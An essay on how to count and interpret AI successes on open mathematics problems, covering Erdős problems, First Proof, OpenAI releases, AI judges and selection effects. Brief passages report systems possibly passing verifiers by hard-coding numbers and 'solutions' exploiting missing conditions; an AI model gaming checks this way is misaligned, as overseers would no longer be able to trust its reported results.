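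Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. For five of them, Aletheia found the published solution, so their listing as open on the website was a mistake. For the other three, it produced its own proof and human auditors later found an older one. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors apparently didn't realise that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

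That left five results that seemed new, three of which settle only part of a problem. On problem 654, for instance, Aletheia found a simple counterexample to the question as listed, but it wrongly answered a version that Erdős had posed elsewhere with an extra condition. The other two results fully resolve problems 652 and 1051. The solution to 652 follows immediately from a published theorem, and Feng and colleagues call the solution to 1051 "slightly non-trivial". Their experts thought none of the five would make a research paper on its own.

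| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct answer | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Same, excluding solutions found in the literature | 8 | 1.1% |
| Same, and apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |
| Same, and resolving the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

The hardest part was finding out whether a correct proof was new and whether it answered the right question. The number of new results fell from nine to five because of older literature, not mistakes in the proofs. People still count the results differently. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, credits Aletheia with solving four open problems in this study.

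### What 13 out of 700 measures

Dividing 13 by 700 gives 1.9%, which is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate at which Aletheia proves open conjectures. The 13 include five literature searches and three partial answers, which raise the figure. The 700 include an unknown number of problems that were already solved or badly stated, which lower it. Aletheia's checker also discarded 488 answers that no human graded, so the count omits any correct proofs among them.

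The definition of success matters here about as much as chance does. Counting 2 successes out of 700 gives an exact 95% interval of 0.03% to 1.0%, while counting 13 gives 1.0% to 3.2%. (These and the other calculations below are illustrations.) The intervals barely overlap, although they describe the same run of the same system.

A rediscovered proof adds nothing to mathematics, but a forecaster who wants to know what a system can do should care about it almost as much as a new proof, provided the system worked it out itself. Feng and colleagues scanned Aletheia's reasoning logs and concluded that it hadn't taken the three proofs directly from the published solutions. They couldn't rule out that it had absorbed those solutions in training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". Counting only new results protects against mistaking memory for reasoning, but it also excludes some genuine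 successes.

Nobody can be certain that a result is new, though. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents a proof as the first autonomous AI solution of an Erdős problem with no previously known solution. The forum user KoishiChan, who had often found earlier proofs of problems that AI had supposedly solved, looked for one and found none. The write-up notes that one may still exist. Kevin Barreto, who obtained the hypergraph solution with Liam Price, also helped produce this result, and he stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

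Further literature searches can only lower the number of results that count as new. People announced AI solutions to problems 281, 333 and 1026 as new before others found them to be redundant with the literature. Collections of problems are affected too. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) dropped one question on re-review because its answer was already in print. Forecasters who react on the day of an announcement should therefore allow for some chance that the result will turn out not to be new.

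### Why rare successes attract false ones

Suppose a system attempts 700 problems and solves 0.3% of them, or about two. Suppose the check accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. About 698 answers are wrong, so about seven of those pass. The system appears to have solved about nine problems when it solved only about two.

In general, if s is the share of problems truly solved and f is the share of wrong answers that pass, the real share of the apparent successes is

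s / (s + f(1 − s)).

With s = 0.003 and f = 0.01, this is 23%. The same check would be adequate on an easier benchmark. If the system truly solved half of the 700 problems, there would be 350 real successes and three or four false ones. When the system truly solves only 0.3% of the problems, most of its apparent successes are false unless the check passes fewer than about 0.3% of wrong answers.

First successes are especially vulnerable to checks that accept wrong answers. If a check passed 1% of wrong answers, a system that could solve nothing would still have about a 50% chance of at least one apparent success on a 68-problem benchmark. With many systems taking the test, a false first success would be almost certain.

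Aletheia's internal checker passed far more than 1% of wrong answers. If all 488 answers it rejected were wrong, it passed 137 of 625 wrong answers, or 22%. If some of the 488 were right, the share was higher. That was acceptable because people graded everything it passed. In the example, adding a second check that also passes 1% of wrong answers would cut the expected number of false successes from seven to 0.07, but only if the two checks make their mistakes independently.

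Some published totals count claimed solutions without checking them. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used a language model to read 32,944 mathematics preprints posted between March and August 2026. Among papers whose authors disclosed substantive use of AI, they found 717 records of named open problems, 510 of which the model labelled fully resolved. The model based these labels on the authors' own descriptions of their results, so the 510 are claimed solutions.

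### Referees, programs, Lean and AI judges

Expert referees can consider everything, including whether a proof is new and answers the right question. The First Proof project relies on them to test AI on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that in its second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who wrote them, with two or three referees for each. At least one AI system passed on seven of the ten problems. Referees could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof, which is sensible but makes it less clear what counts as a solve. The judgements are subjective, and somebody has to repeat the work for every new system.

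A result can be true even if its proof contains a mistake. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI checking system he presents as one of his group's own, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and that OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision. Someone counting successes on the day of release would have been right about those conclusions, even though none of the eleven proofs was correct as written.

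Verifier programs are easy to rerun, and Epoch AI tests its own on problem variants that have known solutions. When a program accepts an answer, Epoch notes this on the problem's page but waits for a mathematician's confirmation before adding the solution to its headline count. HorizonMath accepts a formula if its value matches a reference number to high precision. A system could pass by hard-coding the number, so HorizonMath uses an AI judge to catch such tricks, and its results depend partly on that judge.

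Lean removes nearly all doubt about whether a proof is correct, but not about whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reviewing a statement's meaning as a separate task from checking its proof. For example, Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent resolved nine Erdős statements in Lean, but according to Adamczewski and Bloom, these came from only seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. Of the other three, one had an answer that depended on the meaning of "density", one had only two of its three parts settled, and one was resolved only in a variant form. The 2.5% success rate used as prior evidence in the previous section is thus a rate for formal statements, not for problems.

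Careful copying doesn't guarantee a correct statement either. The website had transcribed problem 75 accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated his own problem there. Aletheia solved the version on the website, and only outside experts noticed that it was the wrong one. A Lean proof of that version would have been valid but wouldn't have solved the intended problem. In a calibration study on 100 conjectures, two "solutions" similarly exploited missing conditions. Liu notes a dispute with much higher stakes, over whether the formal statement behind OpenAI's 230,000-line Lean proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, matches the informal one. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom personally reviewed the 18 statements that software had translated into Lean, so the benchmark relies on his reading of them.

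### How far AI judges agree

AI judges can read prose proofs without a formal statement or a specially written program. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 82 open problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Each model submitted one answer per problem. Four models then judged every answer independently, without reference solutions. The table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge considered solved.

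| Model being judged | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi K3 as judge | GLM-5.3 as judge | Qwen3.8-Max as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The four judges unanimously accepted eight of GPT-6 Astra's 82 answers, unanimously rejected 67, and split on the other seven. They therefore agreed on 91% of the answers, but mostly about failures. Of the 15 answers that at least one judge accepted, all four accepted only eight. GPT-6 Astra's solve rate is 18% according to the most generous judge, 11% according to the two strictest, and 10% if all four must accept an answer.

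The judges disagree proportionally more about weaker models, whose counts are smaller. GLM-5.3 solved one problem according to GPT-5.6 Sol and five or six according to the other judges. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the most generous judge of the two OpenAI models, itself included, and the strictest judge of the other five. It may favour answers that resemble its own or be better at spotting errors in weak proofs, and the counts fit either explanation.

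Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may share errors, so we can't tell from their agreement how often they accept wrong answers. One of the solvers, Kimi K3, missed an error for a similar reason. It tested its method for a counting problem against a brute-force program, but both used the same incorrect convention. Li and colleagues want experts who don't know the judges' verdicts to grade a sample that includes unanimous acceptances, disagreements and unanimous rejections. Even the eight unanimous solves are provisional until somebody does this.

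Error rates have been measured for some weaker judges. Liu reports tests on 59 wrong and 35 correct solutions to First Proof problems, in which a judge could reject at most 5% of the correct ones. The judges used gpt-oss-120b, a deliberately weak model. A single judge could stay within the limit only by accepting every solution. Voting across 16 samples caught 36% of the wrong solutions, and OSVerify caught 58%, or 62% after extra training. A judge that misses 38% of wrong answers would add more than 260 false successes to the two real ones in the example above.

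Repeated review by AI models is no substitute for an independent check, though stronger models should catch more errors. Liu and two co-authors put an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, through twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. These reviews found no error, but OSVerify then found one. The twelve clean reviews were therefore much weaker evidence that the proof was correct than twelve independent reviews would have been.

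### Who gets the credit

Even when everyone accepts a solution, the people who run a benchmark have to decide whether AI solved the problem. Epoch had to decide this on two consecutive days in August 2026.

The first problem was to find a polynomial whose Galois group, the group of symmetries among its roots, is the Mathieu group M23. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* rated a solution as a major advance and estimated that five to ten mathematicians had made serious attempts. Six mathematicians, including Xiaoyu Huang and Bjorn Poonen, proved that M23 is the Galois group of a polynomial with rational coefficients. M23 was the last of the 26 sporadic finite simple groups for which nobody had shown this, according to UConn's *Kyu-Hwan Lee and collaborators solve outstanding problem in Galois theory*.

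The team had used AI, but on 11 August Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. Epoch AI credited a solution to AI only if the core ideas had come unambiguously from AI, and it relied heavily on the authors' account of their work. One author said that the boundary between human and AI reasoning wasn't clear. Another said that the human collaborators had made some of the most important decisions.

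The next day Epoch provisionally credited AI with solving the other problem, finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A researcher at Anthropic had announced the solution, crediting three people and Claude. Epoch said it would revise its decision if the people turned out to have contributed significantly to the core ideas.

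When the benchmark launched, Epoch AI warned that an AI company might solve a problem with a large conventional search and less mathematical insight than people expected. In *new hadamard matrices*, Nechita guesses that the Hadamard result took some combination of new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing power and a good harness. If he is right, the result is weaker evidence about the model's ideas alone than readers might infer from the label "solved by AI".

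On 16 September Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but didn't work autonomously. It said its earlier policy had credited AI only for results obtained "completely autonomously", which is stricter than the rule about core ideas it had given in August. For analyses that need a yes-or-no answer, it now suggests counting "human + AI" solutions as AI solutions.

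The rules could give three different counts for these two problems alone. If AI has to work without any human direction, the count is probably zero. If AI has to supply the core ideas, it is one, the Hadamard matrix. If AI only has to be instrumental, it is two, provided the M23 team needed its help. In a pool of 50 problems, these counts are 0%, 2% and 4%, and they differ only because of the choice of rule.

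Changing the rules partway through a series can also look like progress. Epoch reduced that risk by relabelling several earlier solutions when it introduced the new category, but anyone using counts saved before September would have to redo them.

Forecasters should use the strict count to predict when AI will do research without people. The broad count is better for predicting how quickly open problems will be solved, because it includes problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

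## Unreported failures and the missing denominator

Once people agree on which solutions count, they still need to know how many problems the system failed to solve. Google DeepMind gave that number for Aletheia, but most developers who announce a solution don't. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complains that "successes are announced and failures are not". He adds that developers often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing power used, the amount of human help or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

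Tao frames the debate about AI in mathematics as a question of which tools can do which research tasks, at what expense, with how much supervision, and at what success rate. An announced solution identifies the task but not the success rate.

Adamczewski and Bloom list five shortcomings of announced results. They take four from Tao's essay (reporting bias, undisclosed costs, unknown human guidance and contamination) and add the lack of comparison between models on the same problems. All five apply to the ten results that OpenAI obtained with an internal version of Astra and released on 1 August 2026.

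Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that the team had also tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed on the day of the release that this number was missing. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated on Mastodon a rumour from a mathematician's blog that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate about 2%.

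OpenAI gave a cost of about $2,000, which thezvi read as the total for all ten solutions and Willison read as the cost of each. Either way, the figure leaves out the failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that developers hadn't published the prompts and interactions behind results like these, so a mathematically skilled user may have guided the search.

Contamination is a matter of degree. Henry Yuen, who had spent years on one of the ten problems, a theorem about repeated quantum games, said the AI's proof starts where his 2016 paper left off. The model built on earlier work, as human mathematicians do, which is very different from copying a finished solution but also different from starting from nothing.

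OpenAI also didn't report running any older model on the ten problems. Within a day Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had solved five of them with his company's Fable model, using a generic prompt and no internet access. So for at least half the list, the results don't show that Astra could do something its competitors couldn't. Fable's five solutions don't show that it solves 50% of major open problems either, because Alpöge was working from a list of problems that an AI had just solved.

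### How often a large pool produces a success

The rule of three came from the chance that a system fails on every problem it tries, which is (1 − p)ᵐ for m problems. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

A system that solves 0.3% of problems, roughly Aletheia's rate on the strictest reading, has an 88% chance of solving at least one in a pool of 700 but only a 4% chance in a pool of 15. (This and the other calculations below are illustrations.) We should therefore expect a success in the larger pool from a weak system as well as a strong one.

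The pool of attempts gets even larger when many groups are searching. Scientific American describes AI companies searching the mathematical literature for open problems that their models can solve, and amateurs do the same with chatbots. Suppose 20 groups each try a different list of 50 problems, using systems with a true solve rate of 0.1%. Each group has about a 5% chance of solving at least one problem, but the chance that at least one group succeeds is 63%. If only successful groups publish, the public will probably hear about one success and nothing about the other 19 lists.

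It doesn't help much if the successful group honestly reports that it tried 50 problems. Among groups with at least one success, the average observed solve rate is

p / (1 − (1 − p)ᵐ),

which is close to 1/m whenever successes are rare. In the example it is about 2%, twenty times the true rate. If the true rate were 0.01%, the successful groups would still report about 2%. The published figure depends almost entirely on the length of the list, so a forecaster needs the failed lists as well.

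When nobody publishes m, the number of problems attempted, the cost of the attempts can sometimes put a limit on it. For OpenAI's August rate to be below 1%, the company would have had to try more than 1,000 problems, which would cost about $2 million at $2,000 each. OpenAI could easily have afforded that, so cost rules out very little here.

### OpenAI's 372 results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger set of results, and this time it gave a denominator. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 groups as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and that 42%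 came with a complete Lean proof.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% | 8.4% to 10.2% |
| Described as a full solution | about 234 | 5.9% | 5.1% to 6.6% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% | 3.3% to 4.5% |

Sampling error dominated the estimates for FrontierMath Erdős but is a minor issue here. The three intervals don't overlap, so the choice of what to count matters more than chance. By the time Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, which lowers the top figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Rounding in the denominator has a larger effect, since the share is between 8.3% and 10.6% if "about 4,000" could mean anything from 3,500 to 4,500.

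The intervals are still somewhat too narrow because the successes aren't independent, and a single advance can add several results to the count. One of the papers proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, and it relies on two other new results from the same release. Four more papers cite the paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

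The larger uncertainty is about how OpenAI picked the problems. Leech and colleagues report that the 372 include 90 from an AI-ranked list of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics. OpenAI can't have tried more than 500 problems from that list, so its model got a result on at least 18% of those it tried, about twice the overall rate. Perhaps the AI ranking is a poor guide to difficulty, or perhaps OpenAI put more effort into famous problems. Either way, the 9.3% average depends on which 4,000 problems OpenAI chose.

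OpenAI also decided which results were good enough to publish. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) repeats the claim that they "either resolve or make substantial progress" on open problems. If OpenAI decided what counted as substantial progress after seeing the results, it could have moved the count up or down. The computing budget varied too. Almost all the results came from one agent working from one prompt, but Leech and colleagues note that the zeta function result didn't come from this procedure, and infer that it took far more computing.

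According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That figure excludes failed attempts. If each of those used as much, the total comes to about 32 hours per published result and 51 hours per full solution. The real totals are probably higher, since failed attempts tend to run until the budget is gone, as all 66 of GPT-6 Astra's did on FrontierMath Erdős.

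Leech and colleagues also contrast the October rate with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but they don't say which problems the 45% covers. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI's big mathematical announcement of the previous month, gives no success rate. The 45% is close to useless for forecasting unless we know which problems were attempted. The same system could solve 45% of 20 carefully chosen problems and 9% of 4,000 collected in bulk, so the lower October rate is no evidence that the later model was worse.

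### First Proof

The First Proof project shows what a controlled test looks like, although its first batch of ten research problems, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. Anyone could enter, participants ran their own systems, and the organisers neither checked whether humans had helped the systems nor graded the answers. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

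Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues took over the testing for the second batch, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). Each problem came with its contributor's unpublished proof of at most eight pages, so all ten were solvable and no system could have memorised the answers. Before the test, the contributors tried several public models on each candidate problem for up to 30 minutes, and none solved any of the final ten. This screening makes the batch harder than a random sample of research problems with proofs of similar length.

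The organisers then ran four systems on their own cloud machines: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses that call public models. Each system got all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to finish without further human input. The referees rated each answer blind as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

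Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing answer. Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of 40% to 89% for that rate, so even a carefully run test of only ten problems can't measure it precisely. The interval is enough to reject the claim that AI systems can almost never do this kind of work. Announced successes alone could not rule that out, however many there were.

The 70% is also the combined result of four systems. If all four had solved the same seven problems, each would have a solve rate of 70%. If they were equally good and succeeded independently, a solve rate of 26% each would be enough, because 1 − 0.74⁴ is about 0.7. Quoting "7 out of 10" as the ability of a typical system is the same mistake as counting only the successful group's list.

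First Proof's third batch, released on 14 October, gives a result for each system. Jiang and colleagues report that ProofCouncil passed on nine of ten new problems, GPT-6 Astra on seven, MerLean on four, Siege on three and Humanize on none. GPT-6 Astra alone passed on as many problems as four systems together had in June. This may well be progress, but Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the batches because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

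Wrong answers could now get negative scores, while a blank scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) adds that Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems. Siege solved three, which is 30% of the problems it was given and 60% of those it answered. The 30% is the right figure for what the system can solve, though the 60% is useful to someone deciding whether to read one of its proofs.

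Ten problems are enough to separate the highest and lowest scores. The Wilson intervals are 60% to 98% for ProofCouncil and 0% to 28% for Humanize. But ten problems are too few to establish that ProofCouncil is better than GPT-6 Astra.

Adamczewski and Bloom worry that this kind of test takes work to referee, and that problems with short, known solutions may not be hard enough for current systems.

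### Fixed pools, registration and disclosure

With a fixed pool such as FrontierMath Erdős, a tester can't quietly drop the problems that a system failed to solve. The source of each solution still needs to be recorded carefully. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, counting all sources, and many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The results page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark lists official runs separately from Epoch AI's other attempts and from outside solutions. Without that separation, a reader could easily mistake 17 out of 68, or 25%, for one model's score.

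Even when the problems are fixed in advance, a company could test ten versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Advance registration addresses this. Before the run, the tester names the system, the problems, the budget and the definition of success, and commits to publishing whatever happens. First Proof came close to this in its second batch. Teams had to let the organisers publish all outputs and logs on 10 June, before anyone knew how the systems would do. Contributors also had to write down in advance how new their argument was and how difficult they thought the problem was, which makes it harder to decide after an AI has solved a problem that it had been easy all along.

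Companies are unlikely to register every internal experiment, so it is more realistic to ask them to disclose their attempts afterwards. OpenAI's October release was a real improvement on August's, but the company promised only statistics about the number of problems attempted, and a list of those problems would be much more useful. With a list of the 4,000, outsiders could calculate separate success rates for famous and obscure problems and run other models on the same ones. They couldn't rerun OpenAI's own model, which remains unreleased. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI declined.

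Even a full list can be hard to interpret, because people don't put the same effort into every problem. In September OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. After the agents solved a related question about fluids, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, and they solved it. Calling this a solve rate of one in six would be misleading, because it would count the five abandoned attempts as full failures. OpenAI's token counts are more informative. About 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens that the agents produced went into Navier–Stokes. A good disclosure would give the effort spent on each problem, including the abandoned ones.

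### When the denominator doesn't matter

Many people think the complaint about unreported failures is misguided, because proving even one hard theorem shows what AI can do, and nobody judges a mathematician by how many of their ideas failed. thezvi thinks OpenAI should have run a control group in August, but still gives it full credit for being the first to get the results and publish them.

For some purposes, unreported failures don't matter. A mathematician who wants to use a theorem has no reason to care whether it was the model's first success or its only one in 4,000 attempts. Even counting the failures, the results may be worth the money. If the rumour of 500 problems is correct and each attempt cost $2,000, OpenAI's ten August results cost $100,000 each. If $2,000 was instead the total for all ten solutions, or $200 each, and failures cost as much as successes, each result cost $10,000.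 Both prices seem low for solving a major open problem.

The existence proof is much less useful for estimating how fast AI is improving. OpenAI published ten results in August and 372 in October, a 37-fold increase. If the rumour is correct, the number of problems tried rose from about 500 to about 4,000, a factor of eight, and the solve rate rose from 2% to 9.3%, a factor of less than five. Some of the rise in the solve rate is probably due to a better model, and some may be due to different problems or a looser standard for what to publish. A forecaster who looked only at the successes would have attributed the whole 37-fold increase to a better model.

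## How the choice of problems shapes the result

Even a developer that reports every failure chooses which problems to attempt, and that choice can affect the result more than the choice of model. In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of 100 open conjectures in one test and none of 68 in another, even though the second test had a larger budget per problem.

### The same models on different pools

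The easier conjectures come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of whole-number sequences, to which contributors often add conjectures. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, started with 2,649 of these conjectures. They asked Google's Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial and interesting, weren't famous, and looked like good candidates for automated proof. An agent built on Gemini then wrote them in Lean. A Lean upgrade broke eight, leaving 492.

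Tsoukalas and colleagues tried these conjectures with AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system. Its language-model agents write partial Lean proofs, other agents rank the proofs so that the search can build on the best ones, and a specialised prover called AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the 492 conjectures. It also resolved nine of 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems. Those 353 were all the statements that volunteers had written by early February 2026, not a selection based on difficulty or interest.

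*OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) turned the 492 conjectures into a benchmark for any language model. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%, GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30%. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with $200 each, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43% and Claude Fable 5 solved 44%. These rates were higher partly because of the larger budget, since solve rates rose steadily with spending.

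| Pool | System and budget per problem | Solved | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS, 492 conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (9%) | 6.7% to 11.8% |
| OEIS, 492 conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8, $50 | 147 (30%) | 26% to 34% |
| OEIS, random 100 | Claude Fable 5, $200 | 44 (44%) | 35% to 54% |
| Erdős, 353 statements | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 (2.5%) | 1.3% to 4.8% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, 68 conjectures | Claude Fable 5, $300 | 0 (0%) | 0% to 5.3% |
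| FrontierMath Erdős, 68 conjectures | GPT-6 Astra, $300 | 2 (3%) | 0.8% to 10.1% |

GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were tested on both benchmarks, and all three scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős. That benchmark's harness also gave them subagents and a library of mathematics papers, but Adamczewski found that neither changed the scores on the OEIS subset. The difference in problems therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap. Changing the problems moved the score by over 40 percentage points, whereas the two newest models led the previous generation by only a few points on the OEIS subset.

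Comparisons across pools can also hide progress. AlphaProof Nexus resolved 2.5% of its Erdős statements in a paper from May, and GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of FrontierMath Erdős in September. The later problems were much harder, so the small difference between these figures understates how much AI improved over the summer. The rise from 9% to 30% on the 492 OEIS conjectures is better evidence of improvement, because both systems attempted the same conjectures and, by Adamczewski's estimate, cost about the same per conjecture solved.

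### Hard problems and neglected problems

A problem can be open because many people have failed to solve it or because hardly anyone has tried. A list of open problems usually doesn't distinguish between the two.

Neglect probably explains much of the OEIS result. For 47% of the 492 conjectures, the database entry for the sequence lists no links or references. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of them. Adamczewski thinks most of the conjectures had received little attention, but notes that citations of a sequence are only a rough guide to how many people have worked on a particular conjecture about it.

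Some of the solutions fit this description. In 2018 Sun conjectured that every whole number above 1 is the sum of two squares and two binomial coefficients of a certain kind. A Claude model disproved this for $7 by showing that 800,322,180 is not such a sum. Other solutions took much more work. One of them, a proof about how a ratio of factorials behaves modulo powers of a prime, cost $130.

Bloom chose the FrontierMath Erdős problems in nearly the opposite way. From the 652 problems still open on his website, he picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting, with no upper limit on difficulty. Each solution, if a person had produced it, had to be good enough for a paper in a high-level journal. He had previously criticised using the whole website as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and how hard people have tried to solve them. According to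 Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

Failed human attempts are evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose that each serious attempt by an expert has a chance q of solving a problem. The chance that the problem is still open after k independent attempts is

(1 − q)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 20% chance of solving a problem (q = 20%), the problem has an 80% chance of remaining unsolved after one attempt but only about a 1% chance after twenty. (This calculation and those below are illustrative.) Most of the easy problems will therefore still be on a list of neglected problems, but nearly all of them will be gone from a list of well-studied ones.

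Problems that are hard for people may not be equally hard for AI, though. Adamczewski and Bloom point to three famous Erdős problems (90, 146 and 183) that AI solved after many papers by mathematicians had produced only partial results. In OpenAI's October release, AI solved problems from a list of famous ones at least as often as the rest.

We can't tell from the two benchmarks how much of the gap between 44% and 0% comes from neglect and how much from difficulty, because the OEIS conjectures are probably both easier and less studied. Separating these effects would require a pool that also includes neglected problems that experts consider hard and well-studied problems that they consider within reach.

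### Uneven problems and depletion

Difficulty also varies within a pool. On HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 13, or 11.5%. Ten of the 113 problems already had known solutions and were included for calibration, and the model solved seven of those. It solved six of the 103 unsolved problems, or 5.8%, about half the overall rate. Three of those six were in the easiest of three tiers, three were in the middle tier, and none were in the hardest.

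GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath Erdős are even more uneven. Adamczewski and Bloom made extra attempts outside the main run, with varying budgets. Counting all attempts, the model solved #74 in all six attempts and #126 in all four, but it failed in all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures. Its 3% solve rate averages over conjectures it solves reliably and conjectures it may have almost no chance of solving.

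When problems vary this much in difficulty, a system solves the easy ones first. Suppose a pool has 100 problems, and on each run a system has a 50% chance of solving each of 10 easy ones and a 0.1% chance of solving each of the other 90. After every run, the organisers remove the solved problems and run the same system on the rest.

| Run | Problems left, on average | Expected solves | Solve rate on what is left |
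|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.1 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 94.9 | 2.6 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 92.3 | 1.3 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 91.0 | 0.7 | 0.8% |

The number of solves roughly halves with each run, although the system hasn't changed. A forecaster who saw only the number of solves might conclude that AI progress was slowing. If the system kept solving five problems from the pool in every run, it would have to be improving, or somebody would have to be spending more on each run.

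This matters for Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems with verifier programs, because Epoch retires each problem once somebody solves it. It also matters for Bloom's website, where people have run one AI system after another on the problems that are still open.

The beta distribution gives a general formula for depletion. Earlier it represented a forecaster's uncertainty about a single solve rate, but it can also describe how the chance of success varies from problem to problem. The average chance across the pool is a/(a + b). Each failure adds one to b, so the expected chance for a problem that has survived n attempts is

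a/(a + b + n).

The problem hasn't become harder. Its failures have made it more likely that it was one of the hard ones all along.

The expected chance of solving a problem falls faster with each failure when a + b is small, which is the case when problems vary a lot. Suppose the average chance of success is 5% in two pools. In a very uneven pool, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.95, the expected chance drops to 2.5% after one failure and 0.5% after nine. In a nearly uniform pool, with a = 5 and b = 95, it is still 4.6% after nine. A first run that solves 5% of the problems doesn't show which kind of pool they came from.

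Even two runs may not be enough to predict later ones. A beta distribution can exactly match the expected results of the first two runs in the 100-problem example. But for a problem still unsolved after ten attempts, it gives a 0.5% chance of success on the eleventh, while the true average is about 0.1%. The beta distribution spreads problems smoothly across the whole range of difficulty, whereas the example has a gap between easy and nearly impossible problems, yet both give the same expected results for the first two runs.

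### Selecting problems by who failed or succeeded

People who build benchmarks often want problems that current models can't solve, so they run the models on a set of candidate problems and keep the ones the models get wrong. Models then tend to score higher on those problems the next time they are tested, partly by chance.

Suppose someone builds a benchmark from the same 100 problems by running the system once and publishing only the roughly 95 that it missed. The system's score on the published benchmark is zero by construction, but on a second run it will solve 2.6 of the problems on average. That would look like a first success on a benchmark where every earlier system had scored zero, but the difference would be due to chance, because the system is the same. In the beta model, the expected score on the second run is a/(a + b + 1).

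The remedy is to rerun the old models on the finished pool before comparing them with new ones. Epoch did something similar for Brian's hypergraph problem. The older models failed every time, which made it less likely that the newer models had succeeded by luck.

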